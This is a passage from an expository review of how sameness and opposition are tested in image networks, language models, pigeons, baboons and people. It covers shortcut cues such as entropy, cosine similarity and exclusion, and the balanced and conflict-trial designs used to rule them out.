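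Puebla and Bowers conclude that the networks had not learned the abstract relation. However, their test families also vary in how much "different" shapes differ, which makes some of the failures harder to interpret. Two different random polygons are usually very dissimilar. In the family of connected squares, "different" means that the squares join at the opposite corner, and in the family of rectangles one side may differ by as little as four pixels. A network that had learned to classify roughly similar shapes as "same" would produce false positives on such pairs, and these were the networks' most common errors on the four new families. This can't be the whole explanation, because the coloured and filled polygons differed from each other as much as the plain ones did and the ResNets still did poorly on them. A cleaner design would keep the size of the difference constant while changing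 the shapes' appearance.

### Near-perfect transfer after pretraining

Tartaglini and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, a network whose first layer can already relate any two patches of an image. They trained some copies from scratch and started others from weights pretrained on labelled photographs or by CLIP, a method that trains networks to match images with captions. The items came from four families: outlines like those of the 2011 test, handwritten characters, coloured and textured shapes, and photographs of objects. Each family had 1,600 objects, with 1,200 for training, 300 for validation and 100 for testing.

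Networks trained from scratch on outlines stayed at chance, as in the earlier work. The transformer pretrained with CLIP did far better. The table gives its median percentage accuracy over five runs for each family used in fine-tuning (further training on the task itself).

| Fine-tuned on | Outlines | Characters | Coloured shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 99.6 | 97.7 | 99.1 | 96.7 |
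| Characters | 55.3 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 91.2 |
| Coloured shapes | 50.0 | 55.4 | 100 | 100 |
| Photographs | 50.0 | 68.0 | 99.8 | 100 |

Tartaglini and colleagues found that fine-tuning on outlines gave near-perfect transfer to everything else, while fine-tuning on coloured shapes gave perfect transfer to photographs and none to outlines. If they had tested the network trained on coloured shapes only on photographs, they would have seen a perfect score in a new domain and missed that the network could not compare two outlines.

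Any two different shapes in the coloured set differed in colour and texture as well as outline, so a network could get every answer right without comparing outlines. To see what the networks had learned, Tartaglini and colleagues made pairs with the same colour and texture but different outlines. The CLIP transformer fine-tuned on coloured shapes classified 89% of these pairs as "same", while the version fine-tuned on plain grey silhouettes of the same shapes did so for only 2%. But the silhouette version also gave the answer "same" for 47% of pairs that matched in colour and outline but not in texture, which is understandable, since texture had never varied in its training.

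"Same" had so far meant identical pixel for pixel, so a network could in principle succeed by matching small patches. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore tested the fine-tuned networks on 1,024 realistic images of three-dimensional objects on a table. The objects were randomly rotated and some were partly hidden, so two copies of one object differed in their pixels. The CLIP transformers reached median accuracies of 80–90% without any training on such images, a result that patch matching explains poorly. No other combination of network and pretraining transferred consistently.

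These figures are medians, so they don't show an occasional bad run. One of the five transformers fine-tuned on outlines transferred much less well than the other four. A tester who trains only one copy of a network could easily overestimate or underestimate how well that kind of network transfers.

### Models that separate objects

If the difficulty lies in picking out the two objects, a network built to pick out objects should transfer better. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* tested six object-centred models and a ResNet-50. All were trained on the original outlines and then tested on thirteen new families, the nine and four that Puebla and Bowers had used. The study covered Premack's three tasks and a fourth, second-order same-different, in which the model judges whether two pairs show the same relation.

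The table gives average accuracy over the thirteen new families for the ResNet and three of the six models. GAMR moves its attention around the image and stores what it finds in a memory. OCRA takes in the image through a series of glimpses. CLIP-ViT is the kind of pretrained transformer that performed so well in Tartaglini and colleagues' experiments. Chance accuracy is 50% throughout.

| Model | Matching-to-sample | Same-different | Second-order same-different | Relational match-to-sample |
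|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65.1 | 68.9 | 66.3 | 62.6 |
| CLIP-ViT | 72.2 | 72.7 | 71.8 | 70.7 |
| GAMR | 81.2 | 79.8 | 72.3 | 69.2 |
| OCRA | 86.4 | 75.9 | 60.7 | 55.5 |

Separating objects clearly helped with matching-to-sample, where all six models beat the ResNet, but the advantage shrank as the tasks involved relations between relations. OCRA's last two scores are weak evidence about the effect of novelty, because it had not properly learned those tasks even on the training family (75.8% and 63.4%). Two other models never got above chance on those tasks. A transfer score is informative only when the learner has mastered the training items. How close the transfer score must then be to the training score depends on the criterion for a pass.

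CLIP-ViT averaged 72.7% on same-different here, against about 98% for outlines in the earlier experiment. Several things could account for the gap. The thirteen families include the near-identical pairs that the ResNets had failed on, and according to the study, Tartaglini and colleagues had left out some of the hardest families. The study also reports means over ten runs, including the bad ones. Tartaglini and colleagues had thickened their outlines to three pixels and searched widely for good training settings. Neither study isolates the cause. Together they show that describing a network as one that "transfers to new domains" is too broad unless the domains are named.

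The same study also examined the Emergent Symbol Binding Network, whose designers had reported that it generalised several rules, including same-different, to unseen icons. The network could not learn the outline images at all. Further analysis traced its perfect scores to a shortcut that worked on the designers' set of 100 simple icons. Although the test icons were new, the network could still get the answer from a feature of the whole set.

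### Changing the training instead of the network

Gupta and colleagues, whose meta-learned networks succeeded where ordinary training had failed, gave both methods the same data, roughly 100,000 images from ten families of shapes. The two methods differ in what they minimise. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights φ that minimises the summed error over all families, Σ Lₜ(φ), where Lₜ is the error on family t. Meta-learning looks for starting weights θ that will give a low error after a small adjustment to each family:

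minimise Σ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ)

The term α∇Lₜ(θ) is one learning step on a few examples from family t. The network trained on four to ten labelled images from one family and was then tested on three more from the same family, and the algorithm adjusted θ to improve those three answers. Comparing the two items helps with every set of images, while details of particular shapes are unlikely to help from one set to the next. Gupta and colleagues think this is why the method favours the relation, though they did not test the explanation directly.

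Network depth still mattered with meta-learning. A network with two convolutional layers stayed at chance on most families, while the six-layer one was almost perfect on families it had trained on.

The practice images complicate the comparison with earlier work. According to Gupta and colleagues, the network trains on a handful of labelled images before each test, and in the test on held-out families those would come from the new family. Puebla and Bowers gave their ResNets no labelled images of the held-out family, so the test stimuli were somewhat less new to the meta-learned network. Still, ten images are far too few to teach the relation from scratch, given that ordinary training on the whole collection left the same network near chance. Most of what the network had learned must therefore have come from the other nine families. The experiment did not include rectangles, straight lines,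 connected squares or connected circles, and it would be useful to test a meta-learned network on them.

### Where the question stands in 2026

The conclusions from 2018 and 2022 about what convolutional networks cannot learn are out of date. Networks of several kinds judge sameness correctly on items they have not seen, and the best pretrained ones do so in domains very different from their fine-tuning images. The remaining failures depend on the combination of training, network and test family.

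The largest models are now tested with relational match-to-sample. In Minegishi and colleagues' task, the option that kept the pattern of the examples always had a shape that neither example contained, and wherever possible new colours and sizes too. A model that chooses by resemblance will therefore pick the other option every time. When answering directly, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the shared pattern in every trial. Among the open Gemma-4 models, the rate of choosing the shared pattern rose with size, from 26% for the smallest to 100% for the largest. For a harder relation, equality of number, GPT-5.4's rate was 82.5%.

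Minegishi and colleagues also made small random changes to each object's colour and size that left every relation intact. Each object stayed within its category, so a red circle was still recognisably red. At the strongest setting, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 92% for a Gemma-4 model with 26 billion parameters, and from about 75% to about 50%, which is chance for two options, for a smaller model. The kind of change that caused errors in the ResNets still affects smaller models, but larger ones are now fairly robust to it.

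### What counts as new after pretraining

Researchers who train a network from scratch know every image it has received, but those who use a pretrained network usually don't. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images that its developer has not released. When Tartaglini and colleagues call an object unseen, they can only mean that it did not appear in fine-tuning. Their photographs and handwritten characters came from published research collections, and the program that draws the outlines is public, so some of these images may have been in CLIP's training data.

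Prior exposure to the test objects matters less when testing sameness. A network can't judge whether the two objects in a new picture match just from having seen a photograph of a teapot, because the answer depends on the pair. With 100 test objects there are 4,950 different pairs, and it is implausible that CLIP's training data included them laid out in the same way with the answers attached. Prior exposure is a greater danger when the answers were assigned to particular items, as in an arbitrary stimulus network published in a paper.

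Pretraining can still help less directly. It may give CLIP good representations of the test items, since the training data included many photographs of household objects, and it may also have taught CLIP something about the relation. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that captions with phrases such as "same", "different" or "two of" could have helped CLIP to separate matching from non-matching pairs. They trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image representations, without changing CLIP, and it judged sameness in new items from the same family with a median accuracy of 80–100%. Much of the necessary information was evidently present before fine-tuning. They also mention the size and variety of the training collection as possible causes, but the experiment can't separate the effects of captions, size and variety.

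The same doubt applies to other abilities of these models. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of unfamiliar images for vision models trained on web-scale data, cites research on whether CLIP generalises well mainly because its test images resemble its training images.

Transfer results can show that a pretrained model now judges sameness among unfamiliar-looking items, regardless of when it learned to do so. But a pretrained model is a poor subject for testing whether a particular course of training produced the relation. The 6,400 outline images that Tartaglini and colleagues used for fine-tuning did not teach the relation on their own, since the same images left an untrained network at chance.

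Generating items at random after the model's training has ended makes it very unlikely that the model has already processed exact copies of them. A random 7-by-7 two-tone pattern, for example, is one of 563 trillion. But a model trained on much of the public web will have processed many similar patterns, and no generator can guarantee an item of an unfamiliar kind. The same is true of words. Minegishi and colleagues named their patterns with strings such as XXX and ZZZ, chosen because they have no dictionary meaning. These strings are common online as placeholders, so the new element is their use as names for these particular patterns.

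Training a comparable network from scratch gives firmer evidence about how the relation was acquired, but it means working with much smaller models. Where that isn't feasible, researchers can at least test the pretrained model both before and after fine-tuning, and describe their items as new to the fine-tuning set when that is all they know.

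## Cues that can stand in for the relation

New test items prevent a learner from answering from memory, but some shortcuts work on both old and new items. The Gradient's *Shortcuts* describes an Oxford experiment in which rats, despite their poor colour vision, seemed to navigate a maze by distinguishing subtle colours. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared only when the researchers controlled for smell. A new maze in the same paints would have misled the researchers again.

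### How varied the display looks

In *Simultaneous Same-Different Discrimination*, Young and Wasserman trained four pigeons to peck one button when 16 icons on a screen were identical and another when all 16 were different. After 4,800 trials, the birds averaged 93% correct on the training displays. They also scored 79% on displays made from 16 icons they had never seen, which looks like good evidence that they had learned the relation.

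The pigeons then saw mixtures, such as two icons repeated eight times each. A bird that had learned to detect "all the same" should have treated every mixture as a clear case of "not all the same". Instead, the birds chose "different" more and more often as the displays became more varied. Their answers followed entropy, a measure of variety from information theory:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the display taken up by icon type i. With 16 identical icons, the only type has a share of 1, and since log₂ 1 = 0, the entropy H is 0. With 16 different icons, each type has a share of 1/16, and log₂(1/16) = −4, so H = −16 × (1/16) × (−4) = 4. Two types repeated eight times each give an entropy of 1.

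Young and Wasserman tested the simpler explanation that the pigeons counted the kinds of icon, using displays that always contained four kinds. A display with thirteen copies of one icon and one each of three others has an entropy of about 1, while a display with four copies of each has an entropy of 2. The birds still chose "different" more often when the entropy was higher. According to *An Information-Theoretic Account of Same-Different Discrimination*, entropy explained 85% of the variance between types of display, and the number of kinds explained 70%.

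Entropy also predicts that pigeons trained on displays of 16 icons will misclassify two different icons as "same", because two different icons have an entropy of 1, which is closer to 0 (16 identical icons) than to 4 (16 different icons). Pigeons consistently made this error. Young, Wasserman and Garner, in *Effects of Number of Items on the Pigeon's Discrimination*, found that the birds did worse on "different" displays as the number of icons fell, while their accuracy on "same" displays didn't change. Wasserman, Fagot and Young, in *Same-different conceptualization by baboons (Papio papio)*, found a similar sensitivity to entropy in six baboons.

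Adding icons can therefore help an animal pass the test without helping it learn the relation. In *Same/Different Concept Learning by Capuchin Monkeys in Matching-to-Sample Tasks*, monkeys that failed with two icons moved on to four, which widens the entropy gap between "same" and "different" from 1 to 2. The monkeys that succeeded with four then went back to two, which was a sensible way to check whether they still needed the extra icons.

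A tester can remove the cue by holding entropy constant while the relation changes. Suppose a display contains the icons A, A, B and C, and frames mark the two icons to compare. The entropy is 1.5 wherever the frames are. If they surround the two As, the answer is "same", and if they surround B and C, it is "different". A learner that responds only to the variety of the whole display will score 50%. This control needs more than two items, because a display of two has zero entropy exactly when the items are the same.

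### A threshold on similarity

A learner can also measure how alike two items are and answer "same" above some threshold. This works unless the test includes near-identical pairs, such as the rectangles that the image networks got wrong.

Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how alike two words are. Language models represent each word as a vector, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?* (Levy, Remus and colleagues, 2015) compared a cosine threshold with classifiers trained to recognise when one word implies another, as "cat" implies "animal". The cosine is the same in either order, so it can't distinguish "cat" implying "animal" from "animal" implying "cat". It still beat every trained classifier on two of the five datasets. Doing well on such datasets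 is therefore little evidence that a learner has acquired a relation that has a direction.

### Why opposites look like synonyms

Similarity can also fail to separate opposites from synonyms. Models learn word vectors largely from the surrounding words, and opposites have much the same surroundings. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the example of "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". The vectors for "hot" and "cold" end up close together, and *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) warns that opposites can therefore score as high as synonyms. A learner that uses strength of association to choose a synonym for "hot" may well pick "cold".

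Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, looked for this confusion in three language models, the largest of which was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Beyond the first layer, cosine similarity hardly distinguished synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words, apart from a slight difference in Llama's last layer. The models did hold the information, however. Diera and Scherp trained a simple classifier on Llama's internal values and tested it on words absent from its training data. With five possible answers, it recognised up to 98% of antonym pairs and 74% of synonym pairs, depending on the layer. Poor separation by cosine similarity therefore does not prove that a model lacks the relation.

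Opposites also tend to occur together in the same sentence, so a learner can use co-occurrence to identify them. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, counted word pairs in 17.7 million sentences of American English. Their score, G², compares how often two words share a sentence with how often they would if each appeared independently. The average score was 2,309 for adjectives with opposite meanings and 120 for synonymous adjectives. Opposites also stood closer together, and the more frequent word tended to come first.

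A model could correctly complete "the opposite of hot is" by producing the word that most often accompanies "hot". Cao and colleagues suggest this as a possible explanation for why earlier language models did much better at naming antonyms than at other relations. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024) compared six models with people and found that the models were well behind on every relation and that antonymy was the outlier.

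Replacing words with their definitions removes most of this cue. In *Evaluating Semantic Relation Knowledge through Bidirectional Relation Prediction from Gloss Pairs*, Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka (2026) gave 17 language models pairs of dictionary definitions in five languages and discarded definitions that contained the word being defined. The models had to label the relation between the two meanings as antonymy, as general and specific, or as whole and part. They answered once for each order of the definitions, without step-by-step reasoning. On average they labelled 50% of the antonym pairs correctly in both orders, and 73% when the prompt included five worked examples.

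Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because a model that always answered "antonym" would score 100%. The models did lean toward that answer. When they consistently mislabeled a general–specific pair, they chose "antonym" 52% of the time without examples and 64% with them.

The F1 score is a better guide because it combines the share of true antonym pairs that a model finds with the share of its "antonym" answers that are correct. Only 78 of the 3,069 pairs were antonyms, so always answering "antonym" would give an F1 of about 0.05. GPT-5.6 Luna had the best score, 0.72 without examples, so it was doing much more than repeating one label. Its score dropped to 0.46 with five examples.

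The test hid the words, so their co-occurrence can't easily explain the lean towards "antonym". Cao, Nohejl and Yanaka suggest that models detect that two meanings are similar but contrasting, and default to "antonym" when they detect nothing more specific. The test left out synonyms, so it doesn't show whether a model would confuse "same" with "opposite".

### When one item gives the answer away

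In the experiments by Levy and colleagues, the trained classifiers often needed only one of the two words. If most training pairs that end in "animal" are correct, a classifier can learn to accept anything paired with "animal", which Levy and colleagues call lexical memorisation. They gave one set of classifiers only the identity of the second word. On one collection, these classifiers scored an F1 of 0.96, the same as classifiers with information about the contexts of the words. On the other four, they scored 7 to 16 points lower.

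Levy and colleagues then kept the training and test vocabularies completely separate, so that memorising a word such as "animal" could not help. Classifiers that received only the second word's vector still came within five points of the best result on four of the five collections. They could still recognise the kind of word that names a category.

To confirm this, Levy and colleagues recombined the words from correct test pairs into false pairs, such as "banana" and "animal". The classifiers accepted false pairs at about 0.935 times the rate at which they accepted true ones, so a classifier that accepted 80% of the true pairs would accept about 75% of the false ones.

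The mathematics explains why. Many of the classifiers joined the two word vectors x and y end to end and compared the result with a training pair, xₛ and yₛ. For a linear classifier, the comparison comes down to

(x ⊕ y) · (xₛ ⊕ yₛ) = x · xₛ + y · yₛ

where ⊕ means joining end to end. The formula compares the first word with other first words and the second with other second words. It has no term x · y, so the classifier has no way to find out whether the two words in front of it have anything to do with each other. (The network that learned equality between random vectors didn't have this limitation, because its hidden layer combined the two vectors and then applied ReLU.) When Levy and colleagues added the missing term, the ratio of false to true acceptances fell from 0.935 to 0.618, though overall performance improved only slightly.

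The same problem later appeared in BERT, an early language model. *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues trained a classifier on BERT's word vectors to recognise pairs of specific and general words. The classifier's accuracy was above 90% when only the general word was new, but below 60%, close to chance, when both words were new.

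Separate vocabularies are therefore necessary but not sufficient. English opposites often carry prefixes such as "un-" or "dis-", and a classifier could recognise these on words that were not in its training data. This may have contributed to the 98% that Diera and Scherp obtained for antonyms. *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (2026) proposes a suitable comparison, which is to shuffle the antonym pairs and the synonym pairs separately, so that each word has a wrong partner, and measure how well a classifier tells the two shuffled sets apart. Any success must come from the individual words, because the shuffling has destroyed the relations.

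### Position and order

The Gradient describes a simple case of a position shortcut. A small network learned to sort pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but failed when the shapes swapped positions. Position and shape sorted the training pictures equally well, so there was no reason to expect the network to use shape.

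In a test with two comparisons, a learner that always chooses the left one scores 70% if the correct answer is on the left in 70% of trials. Putting the correct answer on each side equally often lowers that score to 50%. Language models are also sensitive to the order of their inputs, so asking every question in both orders is worthwhile.

In the definition test, the models averaged 22% correct in both orders on general–specific pairs when given no examples, and got a further 39% right in only one order. A test that used a single order, chosen at random for each pair, would have given a score of about 42%. For most of that 39%, the models gave the same label in both orders, as if "more general than" were symmetrical. When the relation is sameness or opposition, reversing the order can't reveal that a model is giving a fixed answer, because the correct label doesn't change, so the tester needs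 equal numbers of "same" and "opposite" trials.

Training procedures can also reward a sequence of responses. When a pigeon made an error, Young and Wasserman repeated the trial until the bird chose correctly. With two buttons, a pigeon could get every repeated trial right by switching buttons after an error, without attending to the icons. Anyone who trains a learner this way should count only first attempts.

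### Unequal reward frequency

A learner can also do well by favouring whichever answer has earned the most rewards. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* describes an experiment in which baboons chose among coloured shapes that yielded rewards at different rates. The baboons maximised, meaning that they settled on the most frequently rewarded shape. If "different" is correct in 70% of trials, always choosing it scores 70%. Choosing each answer as often as it is correct would score 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

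The imbalance can be much larger in collections of text. One of the five collections that Levy and colleagues used had 13,210 incorrect pairs out of 14,547, so a program that always answered "no" would be 91% accurate. They avoided this problem by reporting F1. In a test of sameness and opposition, it is easier to make the answers equally frequent and report a separate score for each.

Individual items must also be correct equally often. If a grey square is correct whenever it appears, a learner can choose it without looking at the sample, even if the two relations and the two positions are balanced.

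### A balanced set of eight trials

A small test with two squares, one light and one dark, can control for all of these at once. Each square serves as the sample under each cue, with the comparisons in both arrangements, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 trials.

| Trial | Cue | Sample | Left | Right | Correct item | Correct side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SAME | Light | Light | Dark | Light | Left |
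| 2 | SAME | Light | Dark | Light | Light | Right |
| 3 | SAME | Dark | Light | Dark | Dark | Right |
| 4 | SAME | Dark | Dark | Light | Dark | Left |
| 5 | OPPOSITE | Light | Light | Dark | Dark | Right |
| 6 | OPPOSITE | Light | Dark | Light | Dark | Left |
| 7 | OPPOSITE | Dark | Light | Dark | Light | Left |
| 8 | OPPOSITE | Dark | Dark | Light | Light | Right |

Counting the correct answers shows that no single feature helps.

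| What the learner goes by | Trials it gets right | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Always the left side | 1, 4, 6, 7 | 50% |
| Always the light square | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 50% |
| The comparison that looks like the sample | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50% |
| The cue alone (left for SAME, right for OPPOSITE) | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 50% |
| The sample alone (left for light, right for dark) | 1, 3, 6, 8 | 50% |
| The arrangement alone (left if light is on the left, otherwise right) | 1, 2, 7, 8 | 50% |

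Any two of the cue, sample and arrangement aren't enough to predict the correct side, so the learner has to combine all three. Trials 1 and 2, for example, have the same cue and sample, but the answer is on the left in one and on the right in the other.

A learner can still memorise balanced trials, so the test needs a new pair of items, balanced in the same way. A test with only two shades also can't distinguish OPPOSITE from DIFFERENT. Four sample shades, two relations and four rotated arrangements, each showing all four shades as comparisons, give 4 × 2 × 4 = 32 trials. Each shade and each position is correct in eight of them, so always choosing the same shade or position scores 25%. A learner that took OPPOSITE to mean DIFFERENT would choose among the three shades that differ from the sample and get about a third of the OPPOSITE trials right.

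### Conflict trials

In a balanced test, a shortcut gives the right answer on some trials and the wrong answer on others, which are called conflict trials. For a learner that picks the lookalike, these are trials 5 to 8, and it will get all of them wrong. A learner that guesses will get half of them right.

Comparing the two kinds of trial also shows how much a learner depends on the shortcut. Suppose it follows the relation on a share r of trials, follows the shortcut on a share s, and guesses between two options on the remaining share g. It scores r + s + g/2 where relation and shortcut agree and r + g/2 where they conflict, so the difference between the scores is s. Scores of 90% and 60%, for example, would mean that the learner followed the shortcut on 30% of trials, followed the relation on 50% and guessed on 20%. This assumes that it uses the same mixture on both kinds of trial.

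*Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations* (Flemming, Thompson and Fagot, 2013) tested whether baboons and people match displays by relation or by entropy. Eight baboons and eight people learned to match four identical shapes to four other identical shapes, and four different shapes to four other different shapes. They then saw mixed samples such as AAAB, which has an entropy of 0.81, closer to the 0 of an all-same display than to the 2 of an all-different one. A learner that matches by entropy should choose "same", and one that matches by whether all the shapes are identical should choose "different".

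Both species chose "different" more often than chance on every kind of mixed sample. The baboons received food on 80% of the mixed trials whatever they chose, so they could not have learned that answer from the rewards. *Discriminating the relation between relations*, by Fagot, Wasserman and Young, describes an earlier relational matching experiment in which two baboons relied much more on entropy.

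This evidence is limited, because both species performed at chance when the odd shape was at one end of the row, as in AAAB or BAAA. Flemming and colleagues also selected baboons that had already passed a similar task, so the result doesn't describe baboons in general. And it rules out only one way of using entropy, since an animal that answered "different" to any display with an entropy above, say, 0.5 would have made the same choices.

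Levy and colleagues built false pairs from true ones, and these serve as conflict trials for lexical memorisation. For words with opposite meanings, a tester could ask whether "cold" or "scalding" is closer in meaning to "hot". A learner that relies on co-occurrence will wrongly choose "cold".

### Audits with part of the input

Conflict trials test only for shortcuts the tester has thought of. A partial-input audit can find others. The tester hides something essential, such as the sample, and trains a model to answer from what remains. If the model scores above chance, the remaining input contains cues to the answer. The test with classifiers that received only the second word was an audit of this kind.

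The tester has to work out the expected score separately for each hidden part. In the eight-trial set, it is 50% whether the tester hides the cue, the sample or the arrangement. In the 32-trial set, it is 25% if the tester hides the sample but 50% if the tester hides the cue, because the visible sample narrows the answer to two shades, its match and its opposite.

An audit can catch easily overlooked mistakes. Suppose a designer numbers the four shades from 1 to 4 and shows only the sample's match, its opposite and a filler, such as 1, 4 and 2 when the sample is 1. The filler is the only comparison whose opposite, 3, is missing from the screen, so a learner can rule it out without seeing the sample or the cue. Guessing between the other two then gives a score of 50% instead of 33%. Showing all four shades removes this clue.

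Problems like these were common in the image tests of the 2010s. Stabinger, Peer and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Progress of Deep Learning for Visual Relational Concepts*, argued that every dataset then used to test relational reasoning had a shortcoming that made it hard to conclude that a network had learned the relation.

A chance score in an audit is weaker evidence than a high score, because a larger model or more training data might still find a pattern. Audits also hide part of the input, so they miss shortcuts that depend on all of it, such as the similarity of two items or the entropy of a display. The tester therefore also has to run simple rules on the complete test, such as a threshold on entropy or cosine similarity, and a program that picks the word that most often accompanies the sample.

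## Choosing the opposite or ruling out the alternative

A test that is balanced in every respect can still allow a logical shortcut. In the A1 network, a participant could get every derived answer right without any notion of an opposite, by knowing which syllables belong together and ruling out the ones that don't fit.

Alonso-Álvarez and Pérez-González (2017), in *Contextual control over equivalence and nonequivalence explains apparent arbitrary applicable relational responding*, raised this objection to the published demonstrations of derived sameness and opposition. It bears on the older disagreement between Sidman and Hayes, because if people pass opposition tests by using equivalence and ruling out alternatives, the tests don't support Hayes's view that people learn several distinct ways of relating things.

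### How exclusion passes the standard test

The training with squares requires participants to find the item that differs most in shading, but nonsense syllables have no shading to compare. Alonso-Álvarez and Pérez-González suggest that with syllables, SAME becomes a cue for choosing a comparison that is equivalent to the sample, and OPPOSITE a cue for choosing one that is not.

Training under SAME puts A1, B1 and C1 in one equivalence class. Training under OPPOSITE puts B2 and C2 outside it. Since B1 and C1 are interchangeable with A1, B2 and C2 are not equivalent to B1 or C1 either. These relations do not determine how B2 and C2 relate to each other.

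| Test trial | Correct choice | By combining relations | By equivalence and exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAME, sample B1 | C1 | Both are the same as A1 | C1 is in B1's class |
| OPPOSITE, sample B1 | C2 | B1 is the same as A1, and C2 is opposite to A1 | C2 is outside B1's class |
| OPPOSITE, sample B2 | C1 | B2 is opposite to A1, and C1 is the same as A1 | C1 is in a class that B2 is outside |
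| SAME, sample B2 | C2 | Both are opposite to A1 | C1 is ruled out, which leaves C2 |

The last row is the hard case, because the class gives no positive reason to choose C2. As Stewart and colleagues describe it, the participant is looking for something equivalent to B2, knows that C1 isn't, and so rejects C1 and chooses C2. The participant never has to decide that B2 and C2 are the same. A learner can therefore use exclusion to pass the trial that it couldn't pass by remembering past rewards.

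The participant also has to discard the filler, N2. Alonso-Álvarez and Pérez-González say this is easy, because the filler was on the screen during training and choosing it never earned a "Correct". Stewart and colleagues object that nobody has tested whether people automatically reject such an item.

We can work out how much this step matters for a stricter version of the test. In *Transformation of Avoidance Response Functions*, Dymond, Roche and colleagues (2007) used the same network but offered five comparisons, three of them fillers. They used both B and C items as samples, which gives eight kinds of trial. Each kind came up twice, and participants needed 14 correct answers out of 16 to pass.

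Suppose a participant uses the equivalence class wherever it determines the answer but has no opinion about the fillers. The class determines the answer in six of the eight kinds of trial. In the other two, SAME with B2 and SAME with C2, the participant can rule out one item but must guess among the remaining four. The expected score is 12 + 4 × 1/4 = 13, one short of a pass. The chance of passing on any one attempt is about 26%. Dymond and colleagues allowed up to four attempts, which raises the chance to about 70% if the participant guesses afresh each time.

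A participant who also avoids the fillers scores 16. Fillers that are never correct therefore make it much harder to pass by guessing at random, but they don't prevent exclusion.

Eight of the nine people who took this test eventually passed. Three of them had scored exactly 13 on an earlier attempt, one of them twice. That score fits the participant with no opinion about the fillers, but it could easily be a coincidence. The paper gives only total scores, so we can't tell whether the errors clustered in SAME with B2 and SAME with C2, which would be evidence of exclusion.

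### Cues that mean only "different"

To support their explanation, Alonso-Álvarez and Pérez-González created a pair of cues without using physical opposites. Three college students first learned to match B1 to A1 and B2 to A2. These matches stayed correct when the cue X1 was on the screen but were reversed when X2 was, so that B2 was correct for A1 and B1 for A2. Serna and Pérez-González had already studied this kind of control by cues in *An analysis of generalized contextual control of conditional discriminations* (2003).

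In later tests, the students chose items equivalent to the sample when shown X1 and nonequivalent items when shown X2. The two cues also produced the same answers as SAME and OPPOSITE, with both arbitrary and physical items. Alonso-Álvarez and Pérez-González concluded that OPPOSITE had worked as a cue for nonequivalence.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. If X2 and OPPOSITE produce the same answers, X2 may just as well have become a cue for opposition. With only two classes, the two relations pick out the same items.

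In the follow-up, *Analysis of Apparent Demonstrations of Responding in Accordance with Relational Frames*, Alonso-Álvarez and Pérez-González (2018) acknowledged that both explanations fitted the first of their two experiments. The second used test trials on which the two explanations predicted different answers. The students, nine across both experiments, chose the answers that equivalence and exclusion predicted.

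Alonso-Alvarez and Pérez-González (2021), in *Equivalence class analysis of responding consistent with the relational frame of opposition*, looked more directly at what X2 meant. Six college students learned the X cues in the same way, and X2 again produced the derived answers that researchers had taken as signs of opposition. When the students then used X2 with physical items, they matched items that were merely different, although a cue for opposition should have led them to the most different one. A separate cue that meant "different" produced the same derived answers as X2.

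This is a more serious problem for the standard test than the earlier results are. A cue that means only "different" can produce the whole pattern, so the pattern can't establish that a cue means "opposite". Participants in other experiments had to choose the most different item during training, so they may not have understood OPPOSITE as merely "different".

Four other college students later went through a version with the standard physical training, in which they learned to match identical items under Same and the most different items under Opposite. They then formed two equivalence classes and matched items within a class under Same and across classes under Opposite. After learning the usual A1 relations, all four chose C2 for B2 under Same.

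The next phase changed a single link. B2 was now the same as a new item, A2, and no longer opposite to A1.

| | Same | Opposite | Does a relation between B2 and C2 follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual network | A1–B1, A1–C1 | A1–B2, A1–C2 | Yes, same |
| Changed network | A1–B1, A1–C1, A2–B2 | A1–C2 | No |

The changed network is in two pieces, so no chain of relations leads from B2 to C2. Three of the four students still chose C2 for B2 under Same. Exclusion explains this choice. B2 belongs with A2 and C1 belongs with A1, so C1 can't be the match for B2.

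The students had just practised using Opposite between two classes, so they may have assumed, without being taught it, that A2 was the opposite of A1. That would imply that B2 and C2 are the same. Training a third separate class, with its own A3, would make this assumption much less natural and show whether students still choose C2.

### The reply to the exclusion argument

Stewart and colleagues published their rejoinder in 2019, under the same title as the 2018 paper. They argue, in part, that people try to answer consistently because they have long been rewarded for doing so. A student who had been answering by sameness and opposition might therefore change strategy on trials where those relations gave no usable answer, and start rejecting items that had never been correct.

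If so, the second experiment of 2018 shows only what people do when they can't use opposition. The same reply would apply to the students with the divided network. Their choice of C2 when no relation linked it to B2 doesn't show how they had chosen C2 when a relation did link them.

This reply is plausible, but if every answer that fits exclusion can count as a change of strategy, no experiment of this kind could count against opposition. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that more experiments are needed and suggest some. Researchers could test whether people reject a comparison that was never correct in training. They could also induce people to answer by same and opposite, then see whether those people turn to exclusion when the context seems to require it. Alonso-Álvarez replied in the same issue of the journal, and researchers continued the debate with experiments from 2021 onwards.

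Stewart and colleagues also point to work in which young children learned to combine opposites according to the parity rule. In one such programme, the skill carried over to new items and new experimenters. One child made no progress while rewards didn't depend on the answers. This is good evidence that children can learn the pattern from feedback. But with only two classes, difference follows the same rule, so the pattern alone doesn't show whether a child has learned opposition or difference.

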